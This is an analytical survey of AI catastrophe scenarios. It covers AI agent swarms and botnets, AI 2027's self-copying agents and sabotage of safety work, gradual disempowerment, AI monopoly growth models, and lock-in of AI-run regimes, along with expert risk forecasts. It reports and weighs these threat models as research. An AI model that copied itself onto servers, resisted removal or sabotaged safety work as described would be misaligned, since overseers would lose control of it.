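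Security specialists disagree mostly about what would happen after an escape. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes several of them. Numa Dhamani of iVerify considers a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute points out that an ordinary botnet costs its owner almost nothing to run, whereas a swarm of AI agents needs models and a lot of computing power. A company can cut off access to a commercial model, and attackers who use an open one still have to pay for the computers. Greg Notch of Expel complains that Amodei left out the steps between the idea and the result. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, however, says swarms could do many billions of dollars of damage today by compromising a few widely used software suppliers.

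Dhamani's argument is strong against a takeover of the "entire internet", but the financial damage Amodei fears would not require one. Very different networks often run the same software, so a fault in one supplier's product could affect many of them. Lee's argument would fail if the agents could steal computing power instead of paying for it. In *AI 2027*, the safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to hack into AI servers and install copies of itself. No one in this dispute has shown that real agents could do this for long while the servers' owners tried to stop them. Veiga cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which finds early signs of some relevant abilities in current systems, but not at a level that would allow a loss of control.

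Damage of hundreds of billions of dollars would count as a catastrophe in the MIT study but not in the main surveys, which measure catastrophe by deaths. Amodei does not describe this damage as permanent.

Amodei has also described a physical system on the same scale as a botnet. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him imagining "millions or billions of fully automated armed drones", with one AI controlling them locally and a stronger one coordinating them worldwide. The passage comes from his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he is warning about a rogue state. Such drones would be dangerous even if they obeyed every order. They would also take much longer to produce than copies of a program, so outsiders would have more time to notice a drone army than a botnet. Even in *AI 2027*, where a superintelligence runs the factories, robot output doesn't reach a million a month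 until the end of 2028.

### Many small harms and one shock

Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive with accumulative risk. In her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Toby Ord made decisiveness part of his definition in 2020, when he wrote that a true existential catastrophe must be the decisive moment of human history. Kasirzadeh thinks this kind of definition leads researchers to overlook accumulative risk.

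Her list of smaller harms includes manipulation, false information, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses. Suppose that faked videos have led people to distrust every public announcement, automated fraud has emptied many savings accounts, and surveillance has driven honest critics out of politics. Then an attack shuts down the electricity supply for two weeks. A country without these problems would ration fuel and repair the grid. In this one, each failure makes the next more likely: half the population believes the government staged the attack, the banks fail when customers rush to withdraw their money, and engineers stay at home because nobody can pay them.

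Such an ending would look sudden to the people living through it, and the shock need not involve AI. An investigator who studied only the last two weeks would blame the attack and overlook how the country had become so fragile over the previous ten years.

The hypothesis explains why a shock might do far more damage than expected. It is less convincing about why survivors could not rebuild, which is what would make the catastrophe existential. Kasirzadeh also leaves other researchers to determine how much weakening is too much. Without such a threshold, a country's survival of a shock is little evidence against the hypothesis, since a supporter can always say that the country was not yet weak enough.

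*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) makes the more easily defended claim that AI can be an existential risk factor without ever becoming generally intelligent. A risk factor may not destroy humanity itself, but it makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to. The paper's standard example is war between great powers, which could push countries to use nuclear or biological weapons. In the case of AI, a belief that China and the United States are in an arms race over the technology can discourage cooperation and safety precautions and make armed conflict more likely.

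Small changes in an annual risk add up over a long period. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance over thirty years would be 26%. If AI raised the annual chance to 1.2%, the thirty-year chance would be 30%. These numbers are invented, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not estimate the real effect. They also set aside the ways AI might reduce such dangers, so their argument shows that AI could add to existential risk, but not that it does so on balance.

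### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control gradually, even if no AI plots against them and AI abilities never jump suddenly. They argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work and thought, which gives people influence even when they are not trying to use it. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because she earns wages of her own. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of economic output, and pay for work has been about 60% for over a century.

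AI could remove this dependence one decision at a time. A company that has people check every choice is slower than a rival that lets AI decide, so it loses customers and either copies the rival or closes. Young people stop training for jobs that AI will soon do, and a few years later fewer people could take the work back. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, which also weakens strikes and boycotts.

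A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and fairly content, but that reason largely disappears if most of its revenue comes from the profits of AI companies. AI also increasingly produces the art, arguments and companionship that shape what people want, which makes it harder for them to organise against these changes. The effects reinforce one another because companies that gain from automation can spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion.

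Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that governments and markets have often produced terrible results, including genocide. But even the worst regimes needed people and tended to collapse if they could not keep them alive. An economy and a state run by AI might not have that limit.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In a case of relative disempowerment, an economy might grow twentyfold while the share paid to workers falls from 60% to 6%. Workers' total income would double, but their wages would buy only a small fraction of what the economy produces. This could easily be mistaken for success, because workers would be richer than ever. Disempowerment becomes absolute if AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people struggle to afford food and heating.

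The argument is most persuasive about lost bargaining power. Whether people would lose everything depends on how well law and voting work without that power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many governments support them, which suggests that rights can outlast economic usefulness. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and no country has tried to maintain such rights when hardly anyone's work was needed. If voters secured a lasting share of AI's profits early enough, the result might be only relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues would still count a permanent loss of control over most resources as a huge loss of human potential.

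### Resistance and slow institutions

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that both gradual accounts show a society sliding towards disaster with no meaningful opposition. He argues that they include only feedback that makes matters worse, such as profits that pay for lobbying, and leave out the opposite kind, in which people notice a danger and organise against it. He suggests that people's expectations about AI could cause strikes, bans or wars before the technology arrives, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make even a sound bank fail by withdrawing their money. He calls such a break a "social singularity", as opposed to a technological singularity in AI development itself.

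The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that pressure from the economy, the state and culture would make this difficult. But they say little about successful resistance, and events in September 2026 showed that people do act on expectations. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade. Days later Amodei called for slower development. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has since given outside evaluators a place inside the company. President Trump, however, played down the need for his administration to check AI development. Resistance makes the path less certain but doesn't guarantee a better outcome, and Jedlička expects some of the worst disruption to come from the conflict itself. The sudden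 scenario accounts for resistance better than the gradual ones do. In *AI 2027*, a whistleblower, an angry public and a divided committee come close to stopping the disaster.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also think that society will shape the outcome, mostly by changing slowly. They expect AI to be transformative and its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they believe that the speed of human and organisational change, more than the technology, will determine how fast society is transformed. For example, AI may discover a drug very quickly, while clinical trials still take years. They criticise those who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles, among whom they count many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics. They also criticise people who want to protect every existing institution from change. The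 "missing quadrant" is the position that takes both the technology and the obstacles seriously.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view developed from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. Later that year, their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explained why it is hard to find a middle ground between their position and that of *AI 2027*.

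The 2026 essay takes seriously the idea that AI could automate AI research. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones. They had AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. This matters for the step from Agent-3 to Agent-4, which requires good judgement about what to study as well as fast coding.

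Slow institutions would delay some dates much more than others. They could hold up robot factories, new medicines and the use of AI in government for years. But most of the story up to October 2027 happens inside one company, which needs nobody's permission to use its own AI for research. A botnet could also operate without anyone's permission. Gradual disempowerment might take longer if institutions change slowly, but the same competitive pressures would continue unless people used the extra time to alter them. Kapoor and colleagues want much more work on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm. This would fit Kasirzadeh's scenario best, because a society that recovers well from each small harm never becomes fragile enough for one shock to destroy it.

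### What a scenario can show

A good scenario can show that a path to loss of control is coherent. For example, people often ask why anyone would leave a dangerous AI switched on. Kokotajlo and colleagues answer by specifying who would have to decide, how ambiguous the evidence would be, and what the decision-makers would fear losing. Because the answer is specific, a reader who finds it unconvincing can point to the step that fails.

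Scenarios also help identify warning signs. In a research race, these would include AI systems sabotaging safety work and companies continuing to use systems they suspect of doing so. For a botnet, a warning sign would be agents that keep control of hijacked computers after the owners try to remove the agents. Signs of gradual disempowerment would include a falling share of income from work and governments that depend less and less on taxing that income.

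A coherent scenario can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. But there may be other routes to the same catastrophe. If three independent routes each have a 33% chance, the chance that all of them fail is 0.67³, or about 30%, so the chance that at least one leads to the catastrophe is about 70%.

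| Chance of each step | One route of five steps | At least one of three independent routes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 22% |
| 80% | 33% | 70% |
| 90% | 59% | 93% |

A moderate disagreement about each step thus becomes a very large one about the outcome. The total also depends on how finely the story is divided. If a sceptic splits the same story into ten steps and still gives each of them 80%, the total drops to 11%, although nothing about the world has changed. To keep it at 33%, the ten smaller steps would need about 89% each. The calculation should include only steps that the outcome depends on. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that they chose some details, such as the type of government contract, just to be specific, and a different contract would not prevent the catastrophe.

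Real routes are rarely independent. If three routes share their first step and differ in the other four, the chance that at least one is completed falls from 70% to 64%. If they share the first four steps and differ only in the last, the chance falls to 41%. Nearly all the scenarios here share at least one step, since they require AI to become much more capable.

The probabilities also depend on what people do. In his November essay, Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Suppose a safeguard cuts the probability of one step from 80% to 40%. If that step belongs to only one of three independent routes, the overall risk falls from 70% to 62%. If all three routes share it as their first step, the risk halves, from 64% to 32%. A reliable way to make AI follow its makers' intentions would block the takeover in *AI 2027* and the botnet Amodei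 describes. It would not stop drones that obey a rogue state, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment.

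## Economic models of AI monopoly and permanent control

Many scenarios of lost control end with one state, company or group of AI systems permanently in charge of the world. This outcome depends on two claims, that one of them could gain such control and that it could then keep it far longer than any empire has. Either claim could be true without the other. Napoleon took about ten years to dominate most of Europe and lost control a few years later, whereas a world government that took a century to assemble might be very hard to remove.

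### How one country could outgrow the others

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines how a country could dominate the others without conquering them, if its economy became large enough. In recent history, countries have grown roughly exponentially, doubling their output about every thirty years. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant. Davidson argues that AGI, which he defines as AI that automates both physical and mental work, could end this pattern. A country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to spend. The larger economy would then grow faster than the smaller one.

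He describes this with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start and t is time. The equation follows from assuming that an economy's growth rate at any moment is a constant k times its output. Suppose a leader starts with an output of 2, a follower starts with 1, and k is 0.01.

| Time | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's share of the total |
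|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 to 1 | 98% |

Most of the divergence comes just before t = 50, when the leader's output would become infinite. That is impossible, so the equation can hold only until energy, land or new ideas run short. The outcome depends heavily on when that happens. If no economy in this example could exceed an output of 10, the leader would stop growing at t = 40 with six times the follower's output, and the follower would catch up at t = 90.

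Davidson accepts that a lead could disappear in this way, unless the leader used it to take unclaimed resources, such as the Sun's energy, only about a billionth of which reaches Earth. A country that produced 90% of world output and claimed 90% of the solar system could keep that share after everyone else caught up technologically. Davidson doesn't know whether a country with only 60% of world output could also take nearly everything. He notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly, and without that acceleration the main argument fails.

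Davidson tests the argument against four objections, starting with trade. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If the other countries all traded with one another, they would form an economy three times as large and would outgrow the United States. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output, either alone or with its trading partners. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson thinks a similar change could take the United States to about 70%. (A share of 25% cannot grow eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, it would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, or 73% of the total.) The United States and its allies together already exceed half.

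Cutting off trade would also hurt the leader, because no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines a sudden break that reduces every country's output to a third. If output then doubled every year, the leader would recover in under two years, and he thinks a gradual separation is more likely. In the AI supply chain, China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, and it banned exports to the United States in 2024 (Akimitsu 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Gallium is a by-product of common aluminium ores, so other countries could build their own refineries. This supports Davidson's view that self-sufficiency is expensive but possible. But it would take years, and rivals could use that time too.

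Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. A leader has to discover each new technology, while a follower can buy it, steal it or reverse-engineer it. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting methods that already existed. OpenAI's mere announcement of its reasoning model o1 made similar systems much easier to build. American companies would also compete to sell AI services abroad. Their systems might teach workers in Germany to build advanced robots in existing factories there, which would leave the robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that make the United States richer.

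So far, copying seems to work well. Akimitsu counts 164 frontier models released in 2025, 79 from Chinese organisations and 68 from American ones. These counts do not measure quality, so they do not rule out a substantial American lead, but they show that export controls on chips had not stopped China from producing frontier models.

The last objection is that people might refuse to form a bloc because it would set a precedent for excluding them later. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25. Davidson thinks the objection fails for a single country, whose government can stop a faction from breaking away, and perhaps for allies who share an ideology.

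Davidson tentatively concludes that the United States or China probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. A group that had seized power in a coup might make that effort, as might an alliance that wanted to leave authoritarian states behind. Davidson deliberately sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force. This omission matters for the forecast because a follower who understood the equation would see that its position would never be better than at the start, when the leader was only twice its size.

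### Whether a single company could do it

In an appendix, Davidson asks whether one company could outgrow everybody else. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which would give it nearly all of the world's mental work, adjusted for quality. It would then need to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before a rival caught up. He puts the existing stock at about $400 trillion, far too much to buy. But if the company started with $1 trillion of robots and factories that built copies of themselves every month, it could pass this total in nine months, since nine doublings give $512 trillion.

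Davidson had estimated elsewhere that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months and would need more than eight years to pass $400 trillion. He therefore called the outcome unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". In a later edit he raised his estimate, reasoning that rapid software improvement would by then have given the company AI well beyond AGI. The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time, which nobody has measured for factories that build themselves.

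The idea became a public controversy in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Dario Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense", as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. Amodei wrote that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing power, but that this was very different from a future with only one or a few companies. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas also called the story false and described AI as the most competitive market in the world, according to the Chinese columnist 瓦砾村夫 (2026) in *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应*.

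The LessWrong essay *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* explains why someone might believe that an AI monopoly could gain permanent control. A company or government reaches "escape velocity" if its power becomes self-sustaining before the people it threatens can recognise the danger, coordinate and act. Large companies normally lose ground to smaller ones that are cleverer or quicker. A company with superintelligence could start thousands of agents in a few hours, so small rivals might lose both advantages. A commenter added that copies of one AI may cooperate better than AIs from different developers, which would remove another limit on a company's size.

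The essay also explains how this could fail. Napoleon, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan all won at first because they moved faster than their enemies could combine. When their expansion slowed, even bitter rivals formed coalitions against them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did against Germany. The same transition to superintelligence would therefore be much less likely to produce a single dominant power if it took ten years. Possible early signs of a coalition against Anthropic include a price war started by Meta, an alliance of large companies around open-weight models, which anyone can download, and Anthropic's disputes with the US government. Each also has an ordinary commercial or political explanation.

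Revenue growth is one of two measures the essay suggests watching. By the essay's figures, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months, doubling about every two months. Kahn cites a report that it had reached $65 billion by August, up from $47 billion in May, which means growth had slowed to a doubling about every six months. World output is above $110 trillion, so the company's revenue would have to double almost ten more times to equal half of it. That would take about five years at the summer's pace, and hardly any business could grow that fast for so long. Revenue also overstates the company's share of output, because part of it pays for chips and electricity that other firms produce.

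### How concentrated the AI industry is

Competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each firm's share of a market, add up the squares and multiply by 10,000. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four firms of equal size score 2,500, so dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. US agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Akimitsu calculated or collected scores for each stage of the AI industry as of July 2026.

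| Market | Score | Equivalent number of equal firms | Leading share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | About 1,150 | 8.7 | Largest firm, 19% |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 | Three largest firms, 63% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 | Largest firm, about 57% |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 | TSMC, 90% |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | About 10,000 | 1 | ASML, all of it |

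On these figures, Douglas was right that AI developers face real competition, and the monopolies are among their suppliers. A developer would therefore find it harder to take over the world economy as Davidson describes, because it would depend on a Taiwanese chip packager and a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines until it could replace them. But a state that controlled those suppliers could decide who gets advanced chips.

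The score for models is also the least reliable in the table. It comes from OpenRouter, a single platform that passes requests to many companies' models, so it misses large customers that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of the platform's activity, so its users are probably not typical of the whole market. Scores by country show a different trend. When Akimitsu grouped frontier models by their developers' nationality, the score rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, roughly what two countries with equal shares would produce. The 2026 figure covers only 23 models released up to July.

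An index of this kind also treats firms as independent when they may not be. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to trace who supplies, funds or owns whom. One example is Amazon's 2023 agreement to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Ties like this can give one company influence over another without changing either's market share. Cen and colleagues note that their data do not include private deals.

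In an August 2026 podcast, the analyst Dylan Patel argued that Anthropic and OpenAI would control most of the world's usable computing power by 2028, because they earn more from it and can outbid everyone else (Patel (2026), in *Dylan Patel*). If he is right, the market for computing power will be much more concentrated within two years, but it will still have two leaders.

### Why control might last for millions of years

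Dictators have always depended on people who might disobey. *Extreme power concentration*, a LessWrong post, mentions soldiers who can refuse orders and officials who can deliberately work slowly. AI systems might do neither. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that this and other features of AI would make it technically possible to build an institution that pursues the same goals for at least millions of years. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They do not estimate how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

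Such an institution would have to remember precisely what its founders wanted. Written rules leave gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing the goals as a mind, which could be a digital copy of a founder's brain or an AI that had discussed difficult cases with the founders at length. Whenever the rules were unclear, the institution would start a fresh copy of this mind, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. The goals could be almost anything, from preserving democracy to obeying one family.

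Computers can already protect stored data against random damage. Suppose each copy of some data has a 1% chance of corruption before the next check, and the system keeps whatever most copies agree on. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 0.03%. With five, it is about 0.001%. Each additional pair of copies reduces the risk by a similar factor, so high reliability requires few copies. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is false if one fire destroys every copy. The institution would therefore spread the copies around the world, and perhaps later to other planets, so that only a global disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

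Natural disasters would be a serious obstacle to permanent control by people. Finnveden and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimate that natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century. At a constant rate, the chance over a million years is 63%. An institution run by AI would be safe from human diseases, and it could use nuclear power to survive years of darkness after an asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption.

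The remaining threats are enemies and disloyal staff. AI systems would do all the essential work, including policing and defence, and other AI systems would test and supervise them. In an extreme version, each person would have a separate AI watching them. In 2022, renting enough chips to match a human brain cost perhaps $10 an hour, so watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost $700 trillion a year, about seven times world output. The price of computing has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the annual cost a decade later could be from about $2 trillion to more than $100 trillion. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, because the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving to settle space.

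The argument assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, so it needs an answer to Davidson's question. As one answer, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that countries might use AI to make binding promises to each other and set up a global government. Its constitution could then last an extremely long time because no other state would compete with it.

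### Drift, rivals and unforeseen change

Error correction keeps data intact, but it cannot stop an AI from changing its mind for what seem to be good reasons. An AI that acts in the world has to keep learning. Human values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and beliefs, and learning can change all of them. If AI works the same way, its goals might drift. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution reset its systems often, take majority votes among copies with different experiences, and let less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. As a last resort, it could forbid philosophy or stop technological progress altogether.

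These measures would probably slow drift a great deal. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate it, but admit they have no argument that rules out every possible source. They also assume that someone has solved a simplified version of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure rivals about its AI, notes that an AI may help design its successor, which would have to refuse to build any later system without the same commitments. Steering one system reliably is already hard, and making its behaviour persist through many generations is presumably harder. An institution could avoid this problem by never improving its AI, but only if nobody else could overtake it.

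Holden Karnofsky believes that lock-in is possible but is unsure about it, mainly because societies have rivals. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his own earlier treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy". He thinks technology could remove most of the things that have changed societies in the past, such as rulers dying, new generations replacing old ones, and governments being unable to see what people are doing. Competition between societies is different, because better technology also helps the attacker. He credits this criticism to the blog Overcoming Bias.

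Karnofsky gives three ways military competition might still end. The first country with very advanced AI might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months, the major powers might divide up the galaxy by treaty, or settlements in space might turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack. If none of this happens, competition could itself make the future predictable, because the hardest-working and most aggressive digital beings would come to fill most of the galaxy. He also considers a future that stays open, perhaps because people deliberately keep it that way.

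A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* doubted that settlements around different stars would communicate often enough to avoid diverging. Finnveden and colleagues answer that the settlements would not need frequent contact if every expedition carried an exact copy of the original goals and rules for settling later disagreements. This works against random copying errors but is less convincing for drift caused by learning, since each settlement would learn different things.

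A cause that nobody has thought of could be the hardest to remove. Suppose ten independent causes each give a regime a 0.1% chance of falling in any year. The total risk is about 1% a year, so the regime lasts about a hundred years on average. If its AI completely removes nine of the causes, the average rises to about a thousand years, still far short of a million. But the regime might learn from its narrow escapes. If the annual risk started at 0.1% and halved every century, the chance that the regime would never fall would be about 82%. Million-year control therefore requires an annual risk that is extremely low from the start or keeps falling, because even a constant risk of one in 100,000 a year would almost certainly end the regime within that time.

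Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a civilisation could last for millions of years if it stays on Earth and accepts complete stagnation. They are less sure about longer periods, when the civilisation might encounter aliens or unknown physical events. They also worry about computer security, since one successful attack might do more damage in a world with a single centre of power.

### How long regimes and monopolies have lasted

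No regime has lasted anywhere near a million years. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, the Soviet Union 69, and the Aztec empire about a century. Commercial monopolies have not been permanent either. Standard Oil controlled most American oil refining for about thirty years before the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911. The East India Company kept its legal monopoly on British trade with India, with interruptions, from 1600 until Parliament ended it in 1813.

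These cases were chosen because they are famous, so they can't provide an average lifetime, but they show how much more durable a regime would have to be for the lock-in argument to hold. A regime with an even chance of lasting a century has a hazard rate of about 0.7% a year. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the rate would have to be ten thousand times lower, about one in 1.4 million a year.

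Finnveden and colleagues reply that past regimes fell for reasons that AI could remove. Foreign armies defeated some of them, rulers grew old, new technologies favoured new values, and soldiers or officials rebelled. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and loyal AI would not rebel. They are right that the history of human institutions is weak evidence about institutions without human staff. But removing one cause of collapse may not prolong a regime much. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, which they cite, found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because something else would soon bring him down. They also cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Both claims could be true, since a regime can outlive its leader and still change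 its beliefs.

The two monopolies ended because a government stronger than the company decided to end them. An AI company would face the same threat, and Davidson accepts that it would have to hold off government intervention throughout. The two cases are therefore stronger evidence against a lasting private monopoly than against a lasting world government, which would have no stronger government above it.

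### Which assumptions can be checked

| Assumption | Possible test | When an answer could come |
|---|---|---|
| Followers copy new technology slowly | How long rivals take to match each leading model | Now |
| One company is pulling away from the rest | Revenue growth and shares of computing power | Now, and Patel's forecast by 2028 |
| AI keeps its goals as it learns | Experiments that retrain AI systems or let them train successors | Now, over short periods |
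| Factories can copy themselves within months | How long an automated factory takes to build another | Once somebody builds one |
| Larger economies grow faster | Growth in countries that have automated most work | After AGI |
| A regime's yearly risk of falling gets close to zero and stays there | None within a human lifetime | Too late to act on |

Early evidence would mostly bear on how quickly dominance could arise. Davidson's route to dominance looks much less likely if rivals continue to match leading models within months, and more likely if the delay grows to several years while one country's share of computing power rises. Neither result would be much evidence of how long control would last. Observing a regime survive for years would add little, because a regime with a one in a thousand chance of ending each year has a 97% chance of surviving for thirty years, and one with a one in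 a million chance is almost certain to survive that long.

Researchers can study lock-in on a small scale, however. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which people and an AI estimate the same unknown quantity and partly trust each other's answers. Suppose the AI tells 100 people its belief, each person gives that belief a weight of one tenth, and the AI then gives each of their replies a weight of one tenth. After one round trip, the belief returns at full strength, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. With any more trust than this, the group treats its own repeated belief as new evidence and becomes ever more confident in a false answer. Other forces pull people away from such errors, and researchers don't yet know how these forces interact with the feedback. Experiments with real chatbots and users could help answer that question. They would test whether AI can make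 a false belief hard to correct, which is a much weaker claim than that a regime could maintain one for a million years.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, roughly how widely good and bad outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third by 2100. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than extinction or an AI takeover, and says he is not confident that the events he has in mind will happen. Nobody could check this forecast even in 2100, because it compares the futures that will still be possible then with those that are possible today.

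## What experts expect, and by when

Researchers estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe mostly by asking people who study AI or have a good record as forecasters, because scenarios and economic models can show how a catastrophe might happen but not how likely it is. The most detailed recent answers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 and plans to continue through 2028. Members answer a new set of questions roughly every month. The panel began with more than 300 experts, of whom 119 worked on AI policy and most of the rest were computer scientists, economists or people in the AI industry. It also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public.

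### The panel's odds of catastrophe

The panel's ninth wave of questions ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Members gave the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, which again meant the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. They answered once for a world in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and once for a world in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave these probabilities:

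| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever grow large enough to count. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

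These are not probabilities of an existential catastrophe. A pandemic that killed 15% of humanity would count even if the survivors recovered fully. A takeover that left nearly everyone alive would not count. The five-year limit also excludes most of what Kulveit and colleagues describe, since people could lose control of their societies over decades without a tenth of humanity dying in any five-year period. The question therefore covers decisive risk much better than accumulative risk.

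The experts' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 is 15% if progress is rapid, and the median expert attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's median share is roughly 30%. Those who attributed a high share to AI argued that it is becoming part of every route to disaster, so a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. That makes it hard to judge whether a catastrophe was "directly caused by AI." If an arms race over AI led to a nuclear war, two forecasters who agreed on every fact might still classify the war differently.

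### Yearly risk

A hazard rate makes forecasts over different periods easier to compare. In the rapid case, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 99% up to the end of 2030 and 95% up to the end of 2050. If none happens by the end of 2030, the chance of avoiding one for the next twenty years is 0.95/0.99, or about 96%. The twentieth root of that is 99.79%, so the average risk over those years is about 0.21% a year.

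| Period | Yearly risk, slow progress | Yearly risk, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.02% | 0.22% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.05% | 0.21% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.02% | 0.11% |

If progress is rapid, the yearly risk is highest early and falls by about half after 2050. Forecasters may see the arrival of very capable AI as the dangerous time, and expect a society that survives it to have learned how to control such systems. If progress is slow, the yearly risk peaks between 2031 and 2050. Forecasters may expect the dangerous systems to arrive later in this case, since the slow scenario only limits AI up to 2030.

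The difference between 0.22% and 0.21% is too small to be meaningful because people tend to answer in round numbers. If the median for 2030 had been 0.5% instead of 1%, the first rate would be 0.11% and the second 0.23%. The fall after 2050 is more robust, but it would disappear if the median for 2100 were about 14%.

The difference between the medians for two dates also may not equal the median of the individual differences. Suppose three people give 1%, 5% and 8% for 2050 and, in the same order, 10%, 6% and 30% for 2100. The median rises by five percentage points, from 5% to 10%, but the median of the three people's own increases is nine points. The hazard rates in the table may therefore not match the beliefs of any single member.

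### A share of votes mistaken for a probability

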